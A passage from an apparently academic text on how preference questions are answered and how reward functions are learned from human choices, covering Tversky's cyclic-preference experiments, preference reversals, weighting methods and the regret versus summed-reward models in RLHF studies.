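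The method also takes more computation. Choosing among 64 candidate responses takes 64 calls to a reward model, but there are 2,016 pairs to compare. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), which computes an equilibrium over sampled responses, acknowledges that this can require a huge amount of computation and that its results inherit any biases of the preference model. Finding the equilibrium can also be difficult. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one standard algorithm converges quickly if there is an equilibrium that uses every response. This condition fails even in simple cases like the 55–45 split, where the equilibrium uses only A. Most methods add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains guarantees a single equilibrium.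 The penalty also changes which policy is the solution.

Results so far show that the approach is practical. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that Direct Nash Optimization brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. But GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the training preferences, so this is weak evidence about learning from people who disagree.

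Nash learning makes its own assumption, that people's preference for a mixture of policies is the average of their preferences for the policies in it. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) describes two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. If 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, the equilibrium always uses it. But a majority may prefer a half-and-half mixture to either policy, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed. Bhatia and colleagues propose asking people to compare policies on each criterion separately, then looking for a mixture that does well enough on all of them. In their driving study, people preferred the result to the ordinary equilibrium. The comparisons don't determine what counts as "well enough", so the designer has to set a threshold, such as satisfying at least 40% of people on both criteria.

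## Laboratory experiments on how people answer preference questions

The circular choices so far were hypothetical, but psychologists have produced real ones in the laboratory. They have also found that the same person weighs attributes differently depending on how a question is asked. These experiments mostly use gambles, job candidates or simple shapes, because an experimenter can control exactly how the options differ.

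### Predictable cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to lead people into cyclic preferences. Each paid a fixed sum if a spinner landed on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
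| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the payoffs in figures but showed the chances only as the size of the black sector. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and pick the higher payoff. He expected the same people to pick e over a, because the difference in chance between those two is obvious. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. People who follow it choose by the more important attribute unless the options are nearly equal on it, in which case they choose by the next attribute.

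Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern returned for five weekly sessions. They chose between each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money each week. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. The log odds around this loop sum to about 7.7, but they would sum to 0 if each were the difference between two gambles' scores.

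Six of the eight participants had cycles in their preferences, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. Random mistakes should have produced as many cycles in the opposite direction. The participants were almost certain that their preferences contained no cycles.

The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky tested 36 other students in a single session, and 13 of them met the criterion for a cycle with the original gambles. Only six met it when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in payoff were 10 cents instead of 25.

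In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students tended to ignore small differences in ability, so Tversky built new sets of applicants for each of these students, based on the size of difference the student seemed to ignore. About 31% of their triads were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 20% expected if each student had a consistent order and sometimes departed from it. One student, shown his own cycle, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small differences, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

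People can have cyclic preferences even when they consider every attribute. Tversky proved that when someone compares options attribute by attribute and adds up the advantages, and there are three or more attributes, cycles are impossible only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. A ranger who compares this way, and for whom a 20-minute difference in delay counts more than twice as much as a 10-minute difference, will therefore have cyclic preferences among some set of options. Tversky thought people were more likely to compare this way when a question presents the options one attribute at a time, and to judge each option as a whole when the options appear one after the other. The layout of a question may therefore affect whether any reward function can fit the answers.

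### The dispute over how common cycles are

Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight participants had a significant cycle. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain that Tversky's conclusion also remained controversial because his analysis did not let each participant have a different true order.

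Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), raise the deeper objection that cycles in a person's averages may come from changing preferences rather than circular ones. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest. The professor teaches in a different building each day, so the records show a cycle with two-thirds majorities, even though the professor has a consistent ranking at every moment.

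Changing preferences can explain only some patterns of choice. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. Someone whose ranking changes but is always consistent must hold both preferences at once at least 30% of the time, and so must prefer a to e at least that often. The participant chose a over e in three of 20 trials, or 15%. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance could easily account for this participant's departures from such limits (p = 0.34), and they found only one clear violation among the eight participants. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two sets of gambles. One student broke the limits significantly, in two of the three sets.

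Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reached a different verdict on much of the same data. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data as a whole. For Tversky's first participant, a model with no restrictions did ten times better than one that allowed only consistent rankings. Across Tversky's experiment and four replications, they found strong support for a model with cyclic majorities in 41 of 116 people. For 27 people, they found strong support for a model that breaks even the limits on changing preferences. (The total includes 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out, and for whom no data exists.)

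Their most convincing evidence is that cycles can be predicted. In four of the studies, a person's earlier or separate choices indicated whether cycles should appear. The data strongly supported the cyclic models for 20 of the 29 people expected to choose in cycles and for five of the 31 others with data. Some people clearly choose in cycles when the options are designed to provoke them. Cycles are probably much less common with ordinary questions, but Tversky did not set out to measure that rate.

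The dispute matters less to someone fitting a reward function than to psychologists. A single set of scores may also fail to fit the answers of a person whose ranking changes from day to day, and the Bradley–Terry model will then return a compromise, as it does for a group of rangers who disagree.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A different inconsistency appears when people answer two kinds of question about the same options. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired a safe bet with a long shot of roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately.

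| People | Question about price | Real money | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had chosen the bet in question. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated the strength of these preferences at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

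Random mistakes can't explain the results either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which people have the same preference in both tasks but make errors at different rates in each. No error rates fitted the data exactly, and the closest fit predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of all answers and the other 3.1%.

The third experiment was carefully designed to prevent confusion and carelessness. Participants answered everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and a roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. Participants sold the bet for the amount offered if it was at least as high as their own price, so the best strategy was to name the bet's true worth. Lichtenstein and Slovic afterwards interviewed 11 people who had reversed and urged them to fix the inconsistency. Six changed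 an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after learning how a trader could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, buying that back at their own low price, and starting again. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between bets offers no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, but had no differential effect on prices. The ratio between the possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with how many people priced the long shot higher, and at -0.03 with choices. An analyst would therefore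 get different weights from the prices than from the choices. Eye-tracking research has since found that people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when bidding.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals again, this time among casino patrons in Las Vegas. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) designed experiments to discredit the finding as it applied to economics, but the reversals persisted, and real incentives appeared to make them stronger.

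Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that people mostly reversed because they set too high a price on the long shot, rather than because of cycles. They attributed this to scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when the answer is in the same units. A price is in dollars, so the dollar payoffs count for more. Collins and James (2015) argued that a full explanation needs both random choice and the difference between the two kinds of question.

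### Wording

Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording in 1981. They asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. A second group of 155 read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the first program when told that 400 people would die under it.

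Both programs save 200 people on average, so a reward linear in lives saved would value them equally. An analyst could explain the first group's choices by assuming that each additional life saved counts for less than the one before. Explaining the second group's choices would require the opposite assumption. The two descriptions may not be equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" does not explicitly state that the other 400 will die. But people who design preference questions rarely spell out every implication, so their respondents will probably face the same ambiguity.

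### Ranges

Swing weighting asks people to judge how much a change across the full range of each attribute matters, so their answers should change when the range does. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their judgments too little. The error was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers derived the weights by regression.

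Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. If the ranger rates a 30-minute delay at 100 and three disturbed animals at 50, one animal is worth five minutes. If the longest delay is then cut to 15 minutes, its rating should fall to 50. If the ranger makes only 34% of that adjustment, the rating falls to 83, and one animal appears to be worth three minutes.

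How much people's weights respond to range depends heavily on how they are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments and found that direct judgments of importance were insensitive to range. Monat gives Fischer's index values as 0.12 for direct judgments, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute would make up for a change in another. Stating the amounts in the question therefore greatly reduces the insensitivity to range but doesn't eliminate it.

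The remaining error can still change a decision. In an example from Monat, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100. If the cheapest car gets 10 points for price and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, although it saves only $200 and is worse on everything else. Full adjustment for the price range gives the most expensive car 8.2 points and the cheapest 1.8. With an index of 0.62, Fischer's value for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

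Monat concludes that analysts should stop trying to make people adjust and instead ask each person for the best and worst values they can imagine, fix the scale to those, and then use ordinary importance judgments. This would prevent the absurd result with the cars, but it works only if people have that range in mind when they judge importance. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results give little reason to expect that, because weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights based on other ranges.

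Range effects can persist when people are asked for choices instead of weights. In a laboratory experiment, people bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices on offer, apparently because the other price differences then seemed smaller.

### Splitting attributes and switching methods

The list of attributes also affects the weights. In 1988 Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when it was split into more detailed parts. A ranger might divide 100 points into 60 for wildlife and 40 for punctuality. If the list instead split wildlife into mammals and birds, the ranger might give 40 to mammals, 30 to birds and 30 to punctuality, raising wildlife's share to 70 with no change of opinion about wildlife. A designer who knows more about one part of a problem will probably describe it in more detail, and may unintentionally increase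 its weight.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001) had people create their own options and attributes and then weight the attributes with five methods: AHP, direct rating, swing weighting, trade-off questions and a rating technique called SMART. The methods produced different weights, although in principle they should have produced the same ones. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences to people picking their answers from a small set of numbers.

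This can matter a lot when the attributes are close in importance. Suppose the ranger thinks wildlife is slightly more important than punctuality. With AHP's whole numbers, the smallest step above "equal" is 2, which makes wildlife count twice as much as punctuality, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If the ranger instead rated attributes in multiples of ten, the same opinion could be given as 100 and 90, for weights of 0.53 and 0.47. More AHP answers would not correct this exaggeration, because the ranger would round the same way each time.

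### A test of AHP question formats

When methods disagree, we need some way to tell which is right. Millet (1997), in *The effectiveness of alternative preference elicitation methods in the analytic hierarchy process*, compared the formats available in AHP software on a simple problem in which students judged five geometric objects. Because the objects could be measured, Millet could score the answers for accuracy. From least to most accurate, the formats ranked as follows:

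1. Direct estimation, where people give each object a number
2. Graphical multiple bars, where they set the lengths of several bars together
3. Graphical pairwise comparison
4. Numeric pairwise comparison
5. Verbal pairwise comparison, where they choose phrases that the software turns into numbers

All three pairwise formats did better than the two that covered the objects together. One likely reason is that pairwise comparison collects redundant information. Five objects form ten pairs but have only four independent ratios, so the other comparisons can offset a mistake in one. Direct estimation collects only one number per object, so it has no extra answers to offset a mistake.

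Both formats use the same ten pairs, so redundancy can't explain why verbal comparisons were more accurate than numerical ones. The result is surprising, given how arbitrary AHP's verbal scale is, and may depend on the objects compared. If their true ratios happened to be close to the values AHP assigns to its verbal grades, people using words would get an accurate result without estimating any numbers. Another format might be more accurate for objects with other ratios, and Millet's ranking applies only to the problem in the study.

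The most accurate formats were not the easiest to use. The students took about 35 seconds per comparison, or 5.9 minutes for all ten. At that speed, the 45 comparisons that AHP needs for ten attributes would take about 26 minutes. The students' impressions of their accuracy also differed substantially from their actual accuracy, so a designer who lets respondents pick the format that feels most accurate may get worse answers.

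The test could be scored because, as in Saaty's exercise with distances between cities, the true ratios exist apart from people's answers. This also limits what we can learn from it about values. A format could be the best for reporting sizes and still lead people to weigh wildlife wrongly, for instance by drawing their attention to one attribute. The test is still useful for ruling formats out. If people can't use direct estimation to report the relative sizes of objects in front of them, there is little reason to trust it with values.

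### Are preferences built or recovered?

Psychologists and economists have drawn two different conclusions from this evidence. Slovic and others argue that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, the ranger has no stored exchange rate between animals and minutes, and forms one partly in response to the question. The economist Charles Plott argued in the 1990s that people do have stable preferences, but that these emerge only with practice and feedback. On his account, answers to unfamiliar questions are noisy and sometimes biased at first, but improve.

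| Change to the questions | If preferences are constructed | If stable preferences exist |
|---|---|---|
| Asking many more questions in the same format | Random error shrinks, but the weights remain specific to that format | The weights approach the true ones, apart from any bias that practice has yet to remove |
| Switching to another format | The weights shift in a predictable direction | The weights differ mainly by noise when the task is familiar |
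| Practice with real consequences | Any agreement depends on what the practice taught | Different formats converge on the same weights |

Preference reversals support the view that people construct their preferences when asked, because the reversals run mostly in one direction and persist with real payoffs. But in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became less common in experimental markets where people repeated the task and got feedback, as Plott's view predicts. This result isn't decisive, because people may have learned from the market what price to name. A better test would train separate groups in markets with different prices and see whether they ended up with the same preferences.

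Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991) on whether the weight people give an attribute depends on the range of its values. In five, the weights did not change with the range. In the sixth, people judged arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that they could not relate to anything they knew, and their weights changed substantially. Beattie and Baron took this as evidence that people have "true" weights for familiar attributes. This supports the idea that preferences are stable, but an analyst can't easily use such weights, because a weight that stays the same whatever the range can't serve as an exchange rate between attributes.

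Stable preferences also don't guarantee that weights exist. Tversky's participants followed much the same rule for five weeks, but for some of them no set of scores could reproduce it. Most plausibly, preferences are stable in some respects and depend on the question in others. The ranger surely has a stable preference for disturbing fewer animals and arriving earlier, and would give the same answer in any format if one route were better on both counts. The exchange rate between the two is much more likely to depend on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the expected values of their bets, so their experiments concentrate on close decisions, where a small change in the weights can reverse the answer.

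A designer can check this by asking for the same exchange rate in both units. One question would ask how many minutes of delay are as bad as disturbing one animal, and the other how many disturbed animals are as bad as arriving 30 minutes late. If the ranger's preferences are stable and the reward is linear, answers of five minutes and six animals would be consistent. Scale compatibility predicts that minutes will count for more in the first question and animals in the second, so the ranger might answer four minutes and five animals. The first answer makes an animal worth four minutes and the second makes it worth six. If many rangers showed the same gap, collecting more answers to either question would make the designer more confident in that question's exchange rate but would not remove the gap.

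## Experiments that test the choice model used in reward learning

To infer a reward function from people's choices between two clips of an agent's behaviour, an analyst has to assume what people base those choices on. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, assumed that people tend to choose the clip with more total reward. If people judge something else, the inferred reward function can be wrong even when their answers are careful and consistent. Researchers have tested the assumption by teaching people a reward function and checking which rule best explains their choices.

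### Summed reward and regret

A clip usually shows a segment, a short piece of a trajectory. The summed-reward model, also known as partial return, is the Bradley–Terry formula with each segment scored by R, the sum of its rewards. This score doesn't account for the situation in which the segment ends. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total because only the second has hit anything yet.

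In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far behaviour falls short of the best available. They called this shortfall regret:

regret(A) = V\*(start) - [R(A) + V\*(end)]

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(regret(B) - regret(A)))

V\* is the highest return an agent can expect from a given state. The square brackets contain the best total still achievable after the segment, so regret is the amount of return the agent has lost. It is 0 if every move was the best one.

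The two models can make opposite predictions. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for entering an ordinary square and earns 50 for arriving. The square behind the van holds a coin worth 1 point, which offsets the point lost by entering and can be collected on every visit. In segment A, the van drives three squares towards the destination. In segment B, it reverses onto the coin, returns, and reverses onto the coin again.

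| Segment | Reward in the segment | Best possible reward afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, towards the destination | -3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| B, back and forth to the coin | -1 | 44 | 43 | 2 |

The best total from the starting square is 45. B's summed reward is 2 points higher than A's, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose B 88% of the time. A's regret is 2 points lower than B's, so the regret model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time.

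The regret formula above needs a correction when chance affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but the formula would give buying a winning ticket negative regret. Knox and colleagues therefore compare the best expected return at each step with the expected return of the chosen action, both calculated before the outcome of that step is known.

If the task involves no chance, the models agree about segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The drone's routes were complete flights of this kind, so the choice of model doesn't affect comparisons between them. It does affect comparisons between clips that last a second or two.

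### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a 10×10 grid with a van like the one above. The van lost 2 points per square on brick roads instead of 1, an extra point for hitting a roadblock, and 50 points for hitting a sheep, which also ended the task. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars and the goal as maximizing the van's profit. Participants drove the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two rules, and then drove it twice on the map used in the test. Finally, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long.

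The researchers collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They removed 58 for scoring poorly on a test of the rules, and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it didn't. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers. Removing 65% of participants gives a cleaner test of how people apply a reward they understand, but the results may not hold for typical annotators. The exclusions may also slightly favour the regret model, because two of the seven test questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or entering a brick area is ever a good choice. The right answer was yes, which is easier to see for someone who thinks ahead about routes.

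Knox and colleagues scored each model by its log loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the answers people gave. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Model | Log loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights on all three parts of regret | 0.548 | 58% |

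Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, but neither model predicted them well. The last row comes from a model that fits a separate weight to each part of the regret formula. With the weight on reward within the segment set to 1, the value of the final state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state has a weight of -0.53. The summed-reward model would require weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the regret model 1, 1 and -1. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it earned on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as the regret model assumes. Assuming that a fixed share of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models.

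### Why a known reward makes this a test of validity

With ordinary preference data, nobody knows the reward behind the answers, so a wrong choice model can fit well by learning a wrong reward. If people keep choosing segment A, an analyst who assumes they compare summed reward can explain this with a bonus for each square moved closer to the destination. The fitted reward may then have good held-out accuracy on the same map, although the bonus was never part of the task.

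When the experimenter has taught participants the reward, each choice model predicts their answers from that reward, with only the overall scale left to fit. The experimenter can also train an agent on the learned reward and measure how much true reward the agent earns. Both checks use evidence other than the participants' answers, which a test of validity requires.

The experiment tests how people turn a given reward into choices, not whether choices reveal people's own values. Saaty's exercise with distances between cities had the same limit. Participants may also have used preferences the researchers didn't teach them. Someone who simply dislikes watching a van double back would seem to follow the regret model.

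### Agents trained under each model

Learning a reward under the regret model takes more computation because V\* depends on the reward being learned. To avoid solving the whole task again after every change to the reward, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and used the best of them to approximate V\*.

With all 1,812 answers, both models produced agents that drove almost perfectly. When the researchers split the answers into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model produced near-optimal agents more often. They also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward and found no statistically significant difference between the models for any amount of data.

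The summed-reward model did this well only because the researchers had asked extra questions to improve its results. With the 1,437 answers from the first round alone, its agent scored -12.7 on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible. The regret model's agent scored 0.999. In the first round, both segments in a pair always had the same number of ordinary moves, so a bonus for every such move would not change the summed-reward model's predictions, even if it was large enough to make the agent avoid its destination forever. Such a bonus would change the regret model's predictions because it changes which moves are best.

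The second round included segments that ended early, so that people could compare totals over different numbers of moves. Removing just the pairs with these segments brought the score back down to -12.7. A designer who uses summed reward can therefore avoid the worst failures by choosing the right pairs to ask about, at least in a task this simple. Knox and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for the regret model. If people follow the model, unlimited answers about all possible pairs will always recover a reward whose best policies are the right ones.

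### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses the optimal advantage function to explain why summed reward has worked so well in practice, even if people judge by regret. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages.

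Both models therefore add up one number per step and put the totals into the same formula. If people judge by regret but the analyst assumes summed reward, the program will learn advantages, which the analyst will mistake for rewards.

| Move | True reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One square towards the destination | -1 | 0 |
| Backwards onto the coin | 0 | -1 |
| From the coin back to the start | -1 | 0 |

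An analyst who read the learned numbers as values would conclude that the coin is worse than an empty road, but the true reward for entering the coin's square is higher.

An agent trained on exact advantages as rewards still behaves correctly. The best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has less, so the agent can choose the action with the highest immediate reward at each step, without reinforcement learning. Using advantages as rewards is potential shaping with V\* as the potential.

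However, if small errors make the learned numbers around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that maximizes their sum will drive around the loop forever. An agent that picks the highest number at each step does not have this incentive, so Knox and colleagues recommend using the advantages directly. Their explanation also implies that a designer cannot reuse the learned function when the destination moves. The true reward for roads and coins would still be correct, but the advantages would not, because they depend on the best route on the old map.

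The same argument applies to chatbots. Developers usually treat a whole response as one step and train the model as if nothing after it mattered, even when the conversation will continue. This shortcut is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but reasonable if the score is an advantage, because the annotator has then already considered how the response affects the rest of the conversation.

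### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A designer can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this, mostly on the same delivery task.

The first experiment displayed each segment's summed reward or regret next to the clip. Participants were free to ignore the numbers. Designers can't do this in practice, since calculating the numbers requires the true reward, so the experiment only tests whether people's choices can be influenced.

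The second intervention trained participants to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which orders segments from the same starting point by regret. They then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. In the main task, the question also named the quantity they had learned, for example "which path has the highest score so far?" A follow-up experiment trained people on the delivery task and then tested them on a game with a spaceship and different rewards.

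The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage judging by summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage judging by regret. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In this version, one group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to encourage judging by the change in expected return. That change is the uncorrected regret formula with its sign reversed, so good luck raises a path's score.

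Each percentage below is the share of answers that match what an error-free version of the target model would predict. The last column gives the effect on the reward learned from those answers, measured by how often agents trained on that reward became near-optimal.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
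| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same task | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new task | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
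| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people the numbers and training them on the same task both had large effects. Rewording the question clearly helped only for summed reward. In the control groups without tunnels, regret always predicted more answers than summed reward did. This supports the 2022 result, but it also meant that fewer answers could be shifted towards regret.

Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired after learning two games and a difficult calculation. Those trained in regret rated the difficulty of focusing at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained in summed reward.

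The effects on the learned reward are less certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, but training people to use summed reward on the same task made the result worse. They attribute this at least partly to the earlier problem with ordinary moves, because they had chosen most segments at random. Adding 50 artificial answers about segments that reached the destination early improved the result. In the spaceship game, training in regret improved the learned reward without making people's answers fit the model better, so some of the improvements may be due to chance.

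Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people. The significance tests treat all of a group's answers as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the main training experiment, the researchers excluded nine of 19 people from both the control group and the summed-reward group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people the task itself.

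Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered whether their interventions merely helped people understand the reward better. They argue that better understanding should make a group's preferences fit both models better, whereas each model generally fitted the group trained in it best. This is a good argument that better understanding isn't the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because the summed-reward model also fitted the group trained in regret better than it fitted the control group.

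### Measuring a preference or shaping it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that training people to choose a particular clip changes only how they use their underlying reward to answer, not the reward itself. This is their reply to the objection that such training looks more like dictating an answer than measuring a preference. Interfaces influence answers even without such training, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgments to teach it a norm.

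The reply is convincing within these experiments, because the participants had learned the reward beforehand and the researchers scored the agents against it. Swing weighting also changes people's answers by stating the amounts involved, but few would call that manipulation, because it clarifies the question.

The reply is weaker when nobody has taught the reward. If people construct their preferences while answering, the ranger may have no underlying reward that the training could leave unchanged. Many participants trained in summed reward were also evidently applying a rule they didn't fully accept. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. An analyst who knows the rule can still learn from such answers, but should not describe them as showing which clips people prefer.

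Rewording the question is easier to defend than training people with feedback, because it tells them what to judge and leaves the judgment to them. Feedback requires correct answers, which exist only for practice tasks with a known reward. The spaceship game is therefore the more relevant test of training for real uses. In that game, only training in summed reward changed people's choices.

A designer could test the reply by training two groups of rangers, one in each rule, and comparing the rewards learned from their answers. If the training changes only how rangers express their values, the two rewards should lead to similar behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of dataset because they contain different information. In a lottery, for example, judgments by summed reward can show that winning is better than losing, and judgments by regret can show that buying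 the ticket was a mistake.

### Learning from uncertain decisions

Decisions under uncertainty can reveal values that clear-cut decisions don't. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an official deciding whether to quarantine a traveller during an outbreak of a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, every official will let the traveller go, so an observer learns nothing about their values. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

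The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 - *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is *q*, the expected loss is (1 - *q*)*c* from treating and *q*(1 - *c*) from doing nothing. Treating is at least as good as doing nothing when *q* is at least *c*, so we can infer *c* from the lowest *q* at which the doctor treats. A doctor whose threshold is 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

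Estimating c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(pε) decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If the patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and an error of 0.05 requires on the order of 20 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many. If the right decision is always obvious, no number of decisions is enough to estimate c this precisely.

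The doctor's decision is informative because the observer doesn't know the doctor's threshold. This fits with Bıyık's finding that good questions are ones people can answer easily, since the doctor is uncertain about the patient but knows what to do given the odds. A designer could likewise ask the ranger whether to fly the direct route when there is a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a herd below.

Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge an abstract description differently from a situation they experience, a known problem with described choices that real decisions avoid. Their basic result assumes that the doctor knows the true odds and always acts on them. They prove that an observer can still recover c in some cases where the doctor doesn't meet this assumption, such as when the doctor ignores part of the medical record. However, an observer who is wrong about the odds would get the wrong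 weights. A doctor who overestimates the risk of a heart attack will look like one who worries more about missing it.

### Response times and other signs of strength

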